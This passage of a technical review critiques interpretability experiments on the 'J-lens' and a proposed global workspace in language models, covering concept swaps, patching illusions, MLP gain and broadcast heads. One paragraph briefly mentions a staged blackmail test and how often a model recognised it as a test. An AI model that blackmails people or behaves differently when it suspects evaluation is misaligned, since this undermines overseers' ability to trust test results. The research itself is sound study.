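All these swaps use J-lens vectors, so they can't show that the model prefers the J-space to other directions that carry the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained a concept's vector without the lens, divided it into its J-space component and the remainder, and tested each part separately. They did this once for reports and once for reasoning:

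| | Reports | Two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept vector | Activations after "Tell me about" a concept | Activations from prompts that imply a concept |
| J-lens vectors in the component | 16 | 25 |
| Success with original J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Criterion for success | New concept in the top five outputs | New answer ranked first |

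In both tests, the component accounts for only a small part of the vector's variance but produces most of the effect. The researchers conclude that the J-space makes a concept available for report and mediates internal reasoning. The evidence is stronger for one of these conclusions than for the other.

### Why the result for reports is expected

Consider a concept vector for rugby whose J-space component includes the J-lens vector $v_c$ for the word "rugby". Call the remainder $r$. If the decomposition has found the best weights, nothing along $v_c$ is left in the remainder, so

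$$v_c^{\mathsf T}r=0$$

The remainder $r$ has zero inner product with the J-lens vector for "rugby". By the definition of a J-lens vector, this inner product is also the average first-order effect of adding $r$ on the score of "rugby". To first order, the remainder therefore can't promote the word on average, however large it is made, even if the model constantly uses the remainder for other purposes. This matches the injected-thought experiment, in which the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength that worked for the component.

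The derivation isn't exact for real experiments, because gradient pursuit only approximates the best weights, the decomposition might not select the concept's own word, and the effect of a large change on a single prompt can differ from the average effect. But the success rates of 59 and 5 per cent differ in the direction expected from the definition alone, so they are weak evidence that the model itself treats the J-space differently.

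The researchers also rescaled every change in this test to the same magnitude. A component with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance has about $\sqrt{0.065}\approx0.25$ times its length, while the remainder has about 0.97 times its length. Rescaling both to the whole vector's length enlarges the component almost fourfold and the remainder by only 3 per cent. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution when the model runs normally.

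Suppose a push along the component has ten times the effect of an equally large push along the remainder. The two parts would contribute about 2.5 and 1 at their natural lengths, but 10 and 1 after rescaling to equal length. A part chosen for its effect on outputs should already have a large effect per unit of length, so rescaling exaggerates the difference between the parts' normal roles.

### Why the result for reasoning is stronger

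The two-hop test swaps one concept and measures a different word. Removing everything along "France" from the remainder doesn't prevent it from promoting "Paris", so the remainder's failure doesn't follow from the definition. The remainder succeeded much more often here, in 28 per cent of trials. With 90 prompts, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 28 and 61 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues also built these concept vectors, which they call probes, in a way that makes them less likely to contain an answer. For each concept, they averaged activations from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. Averaging should largely remove the answer to any one question, although words associated with every question about a concept, such as France, could remain.

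The description of the two-hop test doesn't mention rescaling. If the two parts were swapped at their natural sizes, the objection about enlargement doesn't apply. The component usually held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, which made it about 0.33 to 0.42 times as long as the remainder, yet swapping it changed more than twice as many answers as swapping the remainder. If the parts were rescaled as in the report test, the component was enlarged about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

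One form of the selection problem remains in either case. As the Eleos researchers argued, selecting directions by their effects on words should favour influential ones, so the J-space component could outperform the remainder because it is more influential in general. Influence alone can't explain why a swap to France produces "Paris" instead of a random error, so the component must carry information about the country. But influence could explain why this part of the information has a larger effect than the rest.

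### A control for general influence

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the J-space component with another part of the same probe that has an equally large average effect:

1. Measure how much the J-space component changes later activations and outputs on unrelated text.
2. Construct a second part of the probe with the same length and the same average effect, without using the vocabulary. For example, one could keep what lies along the strongest channels of the averaged Jacobian and adjust the mixture until the effects match.
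3. Swap each part in the two-hop questions and compare how often the model gives the expected answer.

If the second part worked as well as the J-space component, general influence would explain the advantage, which wouldn't depend on the words or the sparse decomposition. If the J-space component worked much better, the vocabulary would have identified something that influence alone doesn't.

Simpler controls don't show whether the J-space has an advantage over other influential directions. Random directions of the same length usually have much less effect on the output. A rotated dictionary has the same weakness, because rotation moves its vectors away from the influential directions. The test in which the model had to avoid naming France comes closer, because its control removed an equally large amount along the vector for another concept of the same kind. But both vectors came from the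 J-lens, so this control shows only that the particular concept matters.

### What clamping adds

The remainder's 28 per cent success rate might itself depend on the J-space. If a researcher changes only the remainder from China to France, later layers may detect the change and add "France" to the J-space, where the rest of the model can use it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by clamping the coordinates for the words in the probe's J-space component and for the concept's name, which means holding those coordinates at the values they had in an unmodified run. The remainder's success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of its effect required those coordinates to change.

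This supports a route through the J-space, but clamping both blocks that route and holds the original country in place, so the model receives "China" along the J-lens directions and "France" along the others. If the J-lens directions have more influence, the model may answer for China even if it normally combines both sources. Clamping the coordinates to an average over many countries would remove the original country without promoting another. The choice of words also matters, because if the component for France includes "Paris", clamping it also suppresses the answer.

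In the report experiment, clamping reduced the remainder's effect to zero for swaps and nearly to zero for injected thoughts. This result is less informative because the researchers clamped the same word they were checking for in the model's report. They clamped its coordinate at every position and layer. Near the end of the model, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its row in the unembedding, so if the clamp includes those layers, it holds the word's score almost constant. The model then can't report the word, whichever route the information takes.

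### A case where the remainder does the work

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports the opposite result from the same kind of comparison. The researchers exchanged activations at one position and measured how often the model's response was an acceptance. Exchanging only the J-space component left the rate at 45 to 47 per cent. Exchanging only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did exchanging the whole activation. This held for every decomposition they tried, from 5 J-lens vectors to 200.

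At that position, the lens returned "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Swapping the component that contained these words had no effect on acceptance, even though the words look relevant to that decision. Swapping random subspaces or random sets of J-lens vectors had no effect either. When the researchers divided the activations with a sparse autoencoder instead, swapping each part on its own had a large effect, lowering acceptance to 12 and 7 per cent. Complete separation therefore appeared only with the J-lens.

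This result counts against the idea that J-lens directions always win such comparisons because of how researchers select them. It also shows that a decision can depend entirely on content outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues could reply that this decision is automatic, since they found many tasks that don't need the J-space. But they also suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment can contradict the claim that only non-automatic tasks require the J-space. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify tasks as automatic or not before running the interventions.

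### The subspace-patching illusion

Changing a model's output by intervening along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. A version with simple numbers copies the input $x$ to the first and third neurons and keeps the second at 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second. The first neuron has no connection to the output, so all the information passes through the third.

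With an input of 1, the neurons are $(1,0,1)$ and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are $(5,0,5)$ and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher runs the first input but replaces only the part of the neurons' activity along $(1,1,0)$ with that from the second run. The neurons become $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $1+2\times2=5$, the same as in the second run. The patch took a difference in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, and turned it into activity in the second neuron, which can affect the output but which the network never uses.

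To detect this, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect. A surviving effect would have been evidence against an illusion. They also recommend checking how much ordinary activations vary along each part, since they vary very little along a dormant one.

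The J-lens can have this problem too. In the same network, the derivative of the output with respect to the three neurons is $(0,2,1)$, so this would be the J-lens vector for the output. Its inner product with $(x,0,x)$ is $x$, so it works for reading. But adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the vector changes the output by $5\varepsilon$, of which $4\varepsilon$ comes through the dormant neuron. This happens because a derivative includes every path that a change could take, even those that ordinary activations never use.

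Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps work best when the source word's vector is already strongly present in the activation. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the illusion. In the example, the vector $(0,2,1)$ is present in every activation with a non-zero input, yet changing an activation along it still acts mainly through the unused neuron. The arithmetic experiments provide better evidence because the researchers also patched with differences between averages of ordinary activations, and a neuron that never varies contributes nothing to those differences.

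### Later work on parts that outdo the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reviews the debate that followed. Wu and colleagues disputed that a dormant pathway explained one of the cases. Sutter and colleagues noted that a linear map between a network and a proposed algorithm can score higher than the network's accuracy, perhaps because the map learns the task. Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can push a network into states it doesn't normally reach and can activate hidden pathways.

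Tanyel and Ayvaz ask why patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. In one earlier study of sentiment, patching a single direction scored 109.8 per cent, while patching the whole activation scored 100 by definition. They prove that, to first order, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training methods that reward a larger effect tend to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

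J-lens vectors don't come from training of this kind, so the same cause needn't apply to them. But the mathematics helps to explain how a small component can have a large effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations and $w$ the gradient of the measured output. To first order, copying the whole difference changes the output by $w^{\mathsf T}\Delta$. Copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

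$$(w^{\mathsf T}d)(d^{\mathsf T}\Delta)$$

If $d$ points along $w$, the two effects are equal. For example, if $\Delta=(1,10)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the part along $w$ has about 1 per cent of the difference's squared length but 100 per cent of its effect. This is true of any network, with or without a workspace. So when the test measures something close to the outputs that define the vectors, the small variance of the J-space component is not surprising in itself.

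Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the whole-state patch as a reference because it doesn't require choosing a direction. For the two-hop test, the closest equivalent is a swap along the full probe, which Gurnee and colleagues also performed. If a component changed more answers than the full probe, the excess would measure what a researcher can make the model do rather than what the component normally contributes.

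### The same swap with different effects

The best evidence that the effects don't follow from the definition alone comes from swaps that change one kind of answer but not another. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about a passage's language but not the language in which it continued the passage. When asked how to say hello in the passage's language, the model answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still detected a French sentence that Gurnee and colleagues had inserted among the Spanish ones, even though the swap should have made the surrounding language look French too.

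Across eight passages, the reports and inferences changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection of the inserted sentence hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so differences in how easy the word was to read can't explain the result.

The "French" vector produced "Bonjour", which it shouldn't have done if it only promoted its own word. A general push towards French would have disturbed the continuation, which didn't happen. Dehaene and colleagues see a parallel with the human brain, where conscious access matters for reports and flexible reasoning but not for routine processing.

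An experiment on line length gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 must track the length of a line of text to put line breaks in the right places when it continues a passage. During that task, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the reported length. When they asked only for the first letter of the length, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

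The letter is particularly informative because a vector that promotes a number in the sixties would not be expected to promote "S" directly. To produce "S", the model had to work out how the number is spelled and take its first letter, so later processing must have used the new value. The pattern held across 11 passages.

### What the dissociations leave open

The samples are small. Even if none of the eight continuations had changed, a true rate of change as high as 31 per cent would still be compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level. For 11 passages, the limit is 24 per cent. Reports changed on nearly every trial, so the tasks clearly differ greatly, but a swap could still affect continuation occasionally.

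The language swap changed the activations at the question's tokens but not at the passage's tokens, which suggests another explanation. To continue the passage, the model could use attention to retrieve the language from the passage's unmodified tokens, while answering a question might depend more on the question's own activations. The result would then reflect which tokens the model gets the information from, not a difference between workspace content and automatic processing.

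The line-length experiment avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. But the lens showed no numbers while the model was choosing line breaks, so there may have been almost nothing to swap. If both weights were near zero, the swap would barely change the activation, and the line break would stay the same. The experiment still shows that the model can track line length without a readable number in the J-space, but not that such a number would have no effect on line breaks if it were present.

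Two changes to the experiments would close these gaps. In the language experiment, researchers could extend the swap to the passage's tokens. In the line-length experiment, they could add a fixed amount of the vector for a number in the sixties while the model breaks lines, instead of exchanging whatever is already there. If the model continued in Spanish and broke its lines in the right places, the case for separate processing would be much stronger.

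Exchanging the vectors for the English names of languages, or for the digits of a count, tests only those vectors, and others in the J-space could also guide the task. For example, the vector for "español" or for a common Spanish word might help control the continuation. Similarly, a model that is about to break a line might represent that little space remains without representing the number of characters.

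## Whether the model's weights favour these directions

A swap tests how the model uses a vector on particular prompts. The weights are the same for every prompt, so examining them can show whether the model's components are set up to use these vectors in general. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the components are set up this way, because more of the later components read J-lens directions than other directions, and they read them more strongly. Dehaene and colleagues see this broad connectivity as a signature of global broadcasting, the workspace's function in their theory.

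Every later layer can read information from the residual stream at the same token position, and attention can copy it to later positions. The researchers tested both routes.

### How strongly the next layer responds

For the first route, they looked at multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position separately. They took a vector $v$ of length 1 from layer $\ell$, fed it to the next MLP and compared the length of the output with the median for random directions $u$:

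$$\text{gain}(v)=\frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_u\,\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again in the final layers. By comparison, the directions along which single neurons in the preceding MLP write their output had a gain near 1 throughout.

Single neurons are a weak comparison because a concept is usually spread across many of them. The measure is also artificial, since an MLP normally receives a whole activation, and its response to one direction may depend on the rest of that activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gain as a first approximation.

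### Amplification built into the definition

A more serious problem is that the J-lens vectors come from derivatives through the same MLP that the test then examines. Let the matrix $M$ be the MLP's average response to small changes. If we leave out attention and treat the average of a product as the product of the averages, a word's vectors at neighbouring layers are related by

$$v_\ell = v_{\ell+1}+M^{\mathsf T}v_{\ell+1}$$

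The second term contains only directions that the MLP reads, and it gives the most weight to those the MLP reads most strongly. Suppose the MLP reads a single direction $q$ with strength 3 and writes the result along another direction $p$. If a word's vector at the next layer has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along $p$ and none along $q$, the formula adds 1.5 times $q$ to it. The new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with $q$, so when scaled to length 1 it produces an output of length 2.5. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically produces an output of length about 0.05. The first output is around 50 times as large because the formula added $q$ to the vector.

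A rough estimate, which is not a published result, shows how much amplification to expect. An MLP's response can be split into channels of different strengths. Let $m_2$ and $m_4$ be the averages of the squares and fourth powers of those strengths. If the words' vectors at the next layer are unrelated to the channels, the typical gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_2+m_4}{m_2\,(1+m_2)}}$$

For a block with random weights and $m_2=1$, the gain is about 1.2. For a block that responds with strength 10 along 1 per cent of its channels and ignores the rest, it is about 7. A gain of 10 therefore probably means that the model's MLPs learned to respond to a narrow set of directions. But any vectors computed through those MLPs would be biased towards those directions, even if the vectors had nothing to do with words.

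*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* also gives a reason to expect some amplification, since averaging favours directions whose effects grow across layers. The average derivative also describes larger changes, not just tiny ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* added one word's vector in 19 models and found that the changes in the probabilities of all the other words followed the first-order prediction fairly well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled.

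But the definition doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the same calculation applies in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, where the gain is near 1. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could feed the MLP the word vectors from one layer later, whose calculation doesn't involve that MLP. If the gain stayed near 10, the MLP would favour the same directions as the layers after it, which would not follow from the definition.

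### Sorting features by kurtosis

SAE features come from activations, so their directions don't contain these derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the J-lens to get a score for every word, then calculated the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ of the scores, which is high when a few words stand out. A feature for numerical limits had a $\kappa$ of 20.9, higher than about 99.9 per cent of features, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a $\kappa$ of 0.3, and its top words were unrelated to loops.

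The researchers divided the features into six groups by $\kappa$, from the top 1 per cent to the bottom half, and sampled 2,000 from each. The top group had the highest gain, while the bottom half had a gain near 1. This is better evidence than the gain of the J-lens vectors, because these directions were not built from the MLP's derivatives.

But sorting the features by $\kappa$ reintroduces the derivatives. $\kappa$ doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores (doubling them all leaves it unchanged), but it does depend on what remains after averaging. Sorting by it can therefore favour features that later layers read the same way in every context, and those layers may also read these features strongly.

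The top group can also include motor features, which have a high $\kappa$ because they promote a particular next word. A fairer test would exclude them and compare features with equally large average effects on the final vector. If the gain still rose with $\kappa$, the connection with words would matter.

### Features with a higher gain than the lens vectors

In the early workspace layers, the top group of SAE features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these features lie closer to the model's true workspace directions. The result also weakens the objection about shared derivatives. If the construction explained all the amplification, we would expect the J-lens vectors to have the highest gain, because they are built from the derivatives.

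The comparison isn't equal, though, because the top group is a selected 1 per cent of the features, while the paper describes no such selection for the J-lens vectors. Vectors for tokens that the model never represents in its middle layers could lower the median.

The SAE also learns its directions from activations close to those the next MLP receives. A J-lens vector instead averages effects over all the remaining layers, and the number of remaining layers is greatest at the start of the workspace. SAE features could therefore match the next MLP better than J-lens vectors do, even if the model had no workspace. This closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the bottom half of the SAE features come from the same training and have a gain near 1.

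Swapping features would help decide between these readings. If the top features are closer than J-lens vectors to the directions the model uses in reasoning, swapping the features in the early workspace layers should change the answers to two-hop questions more often than an equally large swap of J-lens vectors would. If the features only produce a larger response in the next MLP, the answers needn't change more often.

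### Neurons that read and neurons that write

A high gain could come from a few neurons with large weights, so the researchers examined individual MLP neurons to find out how widely the connections spread. A neuron's input weights define the direction it reads, and its output weights define the direction it writes. For each neuron, they found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity to its weights and recorded which of the six groups the feature belonged to. If the weights favoured no group, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of neurons.

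For input weights, the top group's share reached 42 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the bottom half, and the effect was greatest in the early workspace layers. The groups ranked in the same order for output weights, but the effect peaked in the late workspace layers. The researchers also ran a version without SAE features, comparing J-lens vectors with an equal number of neuron directions from adjacent layers. By chance, a J-lens vector would be the best match for 50 per cent of neurons. The actual share rose from roughly 15 per cent before the workspace layers to between 60 and 65 per cent within them.

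Counting only the best match can make a small difference look large. Suppose the cosine similarities in all six groups are normally distributed around zero, but one group's spread is 10 per cent wider than the others'. That group would contain the best match for about 42 per cent of neurons.

The researchers therefore also measured the strength of the connections. For each direction, they added up the squared similarities above a threshold that only one in 1,000 random directions exceeded. J-lens vectors scored well above random directions, neuron directions scored about the same as random ones, and SAE features again scored higher as $\kappa$ rose. But this measure is also sensitive to spread, and the same 10 per cent difference would almost triple it. Both analyses are better evidence that a preference exists than that it is large.

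The objection about shared derivatives applies to reading but not to writing. The MLP's average response is roughly $M=W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}$, where $D$ contains the slopes of its neurons. The term that enters a J-lens vector is then

$$M^{\mathsf T}v_{\ell+1}=W_{\text{in}}^{\mathsf T}\,\big(D\,W_{\text{out}}^{\mathsf T}v_{\ell+1}\big)$$

This is a weighted sum of the neurons' input weights, so the J-lens vectors are partly made of the same weights the researchers compare them with. The preceding layer's output weights aren't in the calculation, because the derivative starts at layer $\ell$. The tendency of earlier neurons to write along J-lens vectors therefore reflects what the model learned.

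The weights may favour these directions because training rewards a language model for predicting the next word, so neurons should learn to write in directions that promote words. This explanation doesn't require a workspace, and it would also explain why the writing effect is strongest in the late workspace layers.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests how such training could produce a shared format. The components that use a concept must all use the same direction for it, even though only a few of them are active on any one prompt. Many directions would work, but training may repeatedly reinforce the one that promotes the concept's word, while updates in other directions cancel out. A concept that is useful to only one circuit may never acquire a shared direction. Nanda finds the paper's structural evidence largely plausible, but he isn't convinced of every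 detail and suspects some of it may not hold in other models.

### Attention heads that carry the labels intact

The second route depends on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. For each head, a matrix $W_{OV}$ determines how it transforms the information it moves from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave every head in the workspace layers two scores for each set of directions:

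- Gain is the average length of $W_{OV}v$, divided by the average for random directions.
- Label preservation shows whether the vector for "spider" still resembles "spider" more than other words after the head has transformed it. The researchers ranked the original vector among the whole set by its similarity to the output, and averaged one divided by the rank. They subtracted the same score for random directions, so a head that copies everything scores zero.

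The researchers ranked the heads on both scores, judged each head by its worse rank and called the best 1 per cent "broadcast heads". They repeated the selection for neuron output directions, three groups of SAE features and a rotated copy of the J-lens dictionary. The heads chosen for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any other set. Among the SAE groups, the one with the highest $\kappa$ had the highest-scoring heads. Selection alone can't explain these differences, because they chose the best heads separately for each set.

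Another measure was how much the response to a direction varied from head to head. In the weights that determine what a head moves, this variation was much larger for J-lens vectors and high-$\kappa$ features than for other directions. It was somewhat larger in the weights that determine where a head attends. This suggests that certain heads specialise in carrying word-like content. It doesn't suggest that many heads read that content, so the evidence for many readers comes only from the neurons.

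### What the rotated dictionary holds fixed

Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the vector for "spider" stays as close to the one for "spiders" as before. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that the J-lens dictionaries of different models approximately match after a rotation, so a rotated copy might even resemble another model's dictionary. The control therefore rules out the explanation that any set of vectors with the same internal arrangement would have such heads.

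It doesn't rule out the explanation from shared derivatives. If a rotation $R$ acts on the finished vectors, each one becomes

$$Rv_\ell=Rv_{\ell+1}+RM^{\mathsf T}v_{\ell+1}$$

In the example with the single direction $q$, the rotation replaces $q$ with $Rq$, a random direction that barely affects the MLP, so the gain would collapse even if it had come entirely from how the researchers calculated the vectors. The same is true of attention heads, whose weights also enter the derivatives.

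A better control would rotate the unembedding rows before the Jacobian acts on them. The resulting vectors, $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}Rw_c$, would still depend on the model's derivatives but would no longer correspond to words. If their gains and broadcast heads were similar to those of the original vectors, the vocabulary would not be responsible for the result.

Label preservation is harder to explain by definition, because a head could respond strongly to every J-lens vector and still scramble them. The derivatives do give it a small push, however. Suppose a single head with matrix $W$ contributes $aW^{\mathsf T}v'$ to a word's vector, where $v'$ is the vector at the next layer and $a$ is an average attention weight. After the head acts on this contribution, the inner product of the result with $v'$ is

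$$v'^{\mathsf T}W\,(aW^{\mathsf T}v')=a\,\lVert W^{\mathsf T}v'\rVert^2$$

This term can't be negative, so some resemblance between a head's input and output is built in. SAE features don't contain this term, yet the groups with the highest $\kappa$ also had heads that preserved their labels well, so a specialised set of heads probably exists. Researchers could check by computing the J-lens vectors with all attention paths blocked and looking for the same heads.

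### Removing the heads

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the broadcast heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to five sets of randomly chosen heads, with the same number from each layer.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remained, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
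| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reported an injected concept, from 0.54 originally | 0.09 | Slightly higher than 0.54 |

The researchers conclude from the first two rows that these heads work on what the J-space contains and affect the output only indirectly, but the comparison with random heads doesn't show this selective effect. Removing the broadcast heads displaced 33 per cent of the lens words, about 2.4 times the 14 per cent displaced by removing random heads, and changed 2.5 times as many next-token predictions. Relative to the control, removing them therefore affected the output about as much as the lens readout. The random heads matched the broadcast heads in number and layer, but not in how much they normally add to the residual stream, so the broadcast heads might instead have larger effects because they are more active.

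The result for injected concepts is much more selective, since removing random heads didn't reduce the reports. The concepts were injected in the user's message, so attention had to carry the information to the reply. But the definition of the vectors doesn't imply that 1 per cent of the heads would be so important, or that other heads would fail to compensate.

Even so, the researchers chose these heads for their ability to carry J-lens vectors, and then injected J-lens vectors. The experiment confirms that the weights correctly identify which heads carry those vectors. To test whether the same heads also carry concepts in their usual form, the researchers could inject the vectors they obtained from "Tell me about" requests, whose variance lies mostly outside the J-space.

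The broadcast heads also affected the model's behaviour when nothing was injected. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to describe its experience, it normally used words for thoughts, feelings and sensations. Removing J-space content made these descriptions more mechanical, and removing only the broadcast heads produced about a third of that change. Removing random heads had almost no effect. This connects the broadcast heads to content the model produces by itself, but the test measured only the style of a description. Two-hop questions that give the clue early and ask for the answer much later would test whether reasoning also depends on these heads.

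## Whether other methods and other models find the same structure

Nearly all the evidence from interventions and weights is based on J-lens vectors. If the averaging or the vocabulary distorts those vectors, it affects every experiment that uses them. Methods that need neither a Jacobian nor a word list could reveal the distortion, as could tests on models that Anthropic didn't train.

### The steps of a calculation

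The best check of this kind is the arithmetic experiment in Anthropic's own paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the lens readout for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose together through the early workspace layers. Then 21 reached first place at about layer 71, 42 at about layer 79, and 49 in the final layers.

The researchers then looked for the same steps without the lens. To change the sum in brackets from 21 to another value $v$, they averaged the activations from many prompts in which the sum was $v$ and subtracted the average from prompts in which it was 21:

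$$d_\ell(v)=\bar h_\ell(\text{sum}=v)-\bar h_\ell(\text{sum}=21)$$

They added this difference to the activation at a single layer and measured how far the model moved towards the answer that $v$ implies, which is 67 if $v$ is 30, for example. They repeated the test at different layers, and also for the product, 42, and the answer, 49.

Changing the sum flipped the model's answer around layer 71 and had no effect in earlier or later layers. Changing the product worked around layer 79, and changing the answer worked only in the last few layers. These windows make sense if a value matters only between the layer that computes it and the layers that use it. Before the model has added 4 and 17, average activations differ little between prompts with different sums. Once the model has doubled the 21, changing the 21 no longer affects the answer.

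The order alone is weak evidence, because a model that solves the problem step by step has to reach 21 before 42, and 42 before 49. The match in depth is more informative, because arithmetic doesn't require the product to matter at layer 79. This match is also stronger evidence than agreement between the J-lens and the logit lens would be, because those two both use the unembedding. The difference vectors use neither the unembedding nor derivatives, and their labels come from the researchers' own arithmetic.

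Nanda similarly thinks that getting the same result without the lens rules out many ways it could be spurious. He adds that the steps may overlap more than they seem to, because the researchers sampled only some of the layers, and layers 71 and 79 are just two samples apart.

The match shows when the model uses the value 21, but the two methods may still find the value along different directions. The probes for unspoken steps in two-hop questions were also averages of activations, and J-lens vectors captured only 10 to 15 per cent of their variance. To compare the directions here, researchers could remove the J-lens part of the difference vector and check whether the rest still changes the answer at layer 71.

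### When the lens and a difference vector disagree

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made difference vectors for a text's programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation. They removed the J-space component from each vector, which left a probe for information outside the J-space. They then showed the model a snippet of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python.

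Across the four properties, such instructions typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe's score by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe's score by three to six standard deviations, but for some properties the name remained far down the lens's ranking. The two methods therefore disagreed in both directions. The researchers conclude that an instruction can change the J-space without changing how the model represents the text itself.

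The probe may exaggerate this separation. The researchers built it from real examples, so a probe for Python could respond to colons and indentation, which no instruction can add to a JavaScript snippet. A probe built from identical code with different descriptions would better test whether the idea of Python also exists outside the J-space.

### Sparse autoencoders as a second opinion

SAEs are an imperfect independent standard, even though they never use the vocabulary, because their features depend partly on choices unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two such SAEs, each with 131,000 features and trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

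The features aren't basic units either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger SAEs had features that captured information smaller ones missed, so no single size gave a complete list.

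The structure found also depends on the type of SAE. Hindupur and colleagues showed that common SAEs with a simple threshold work best when a flat boundary separates activations with a concept from those without it, while TopK SAEs work best when concepts differ in angle. Some concepts lie along a curve instead of in separate directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line this way, and that a family of SAE features divides the curve into stretches. Another SAE could divide the same curve at different points, and the J-lens vectors for "forty" and "fifty" would divide it in yet another way.

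Even so, a close match between an SAE feature and a J-lens vector would be informative. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a vector among a million random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so a similarity of 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance. A match means less if the feature only detects the corresponding word in the input, since SAEs find such features even in random networks. The feature for numerical limits is better evidence, because it responds to phrases such as "strictly positive", which don't contain the word "limit".

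A missing match is much harder to interpret. If each of five SAEs independently had a 30 per cent chance of finding a given direction, all five would miss it about 17 per cent of the time. SAEs can also easily miss some directions because they are trained to reconstruct activations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction the lens selects may explain arbitrarily little of the variance in activations. If a direction explains 0.1 per cent, learning it barely reduces an SAE's reconstruction error, even if the model's later layers respond to it strongly.

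Most SAE features also have no counterpart among the J-lens vectors. After excluding features tied to the next word, Gurnee and colleagues find that the share whose lens readout points sharply to a few words starts to rise near the beginning of the workspace layers and peaks at about 15 per cent. Many of the others track syntax or formatting, which the lens isn't meant to find. These features would count against the J-space only if they also supported reports and flexible reasoning.

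The two methods can also correct each other. One SAE feature responded to passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, which suggested a label such as "technical writing". The J-lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the same feature, and some of the passages were in fact from hoax or April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the feature in the staged blackmail test, the model identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The hoax papers are better evidence for the J-lens reading than this drop is, because suppressing a direction that promotes "fake" should make the model write such words less often anyway.

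### An audit with three tools

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with SAEs and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences. They gave an automated investigator one of the three tools and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. Another model scored each judgment from 0 to 10 for correctness and evidence. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with NLAs on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 with the J-lens and 10.0 and 9.9 with NLAs. The researchers report that the J-lens did modestly better than SAEs on four claims and worse on one.

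The correct answers came from an earlier paper that had used NLAs, so the investigator with NLAs had an advantage. One disputed claim concerned an English message that the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be Russian before it reached the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed no Russian words that early. The lens may have missed the idea, or the NLA descriptions may have been wrong, since training can reward an NLA for descriptions that have no basis in the activation. Researchers could test this by removing a separately obtained "Russian" direction from the early tokens and checking whether the model still replied in Russian.

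### Similar dictionaries in different models

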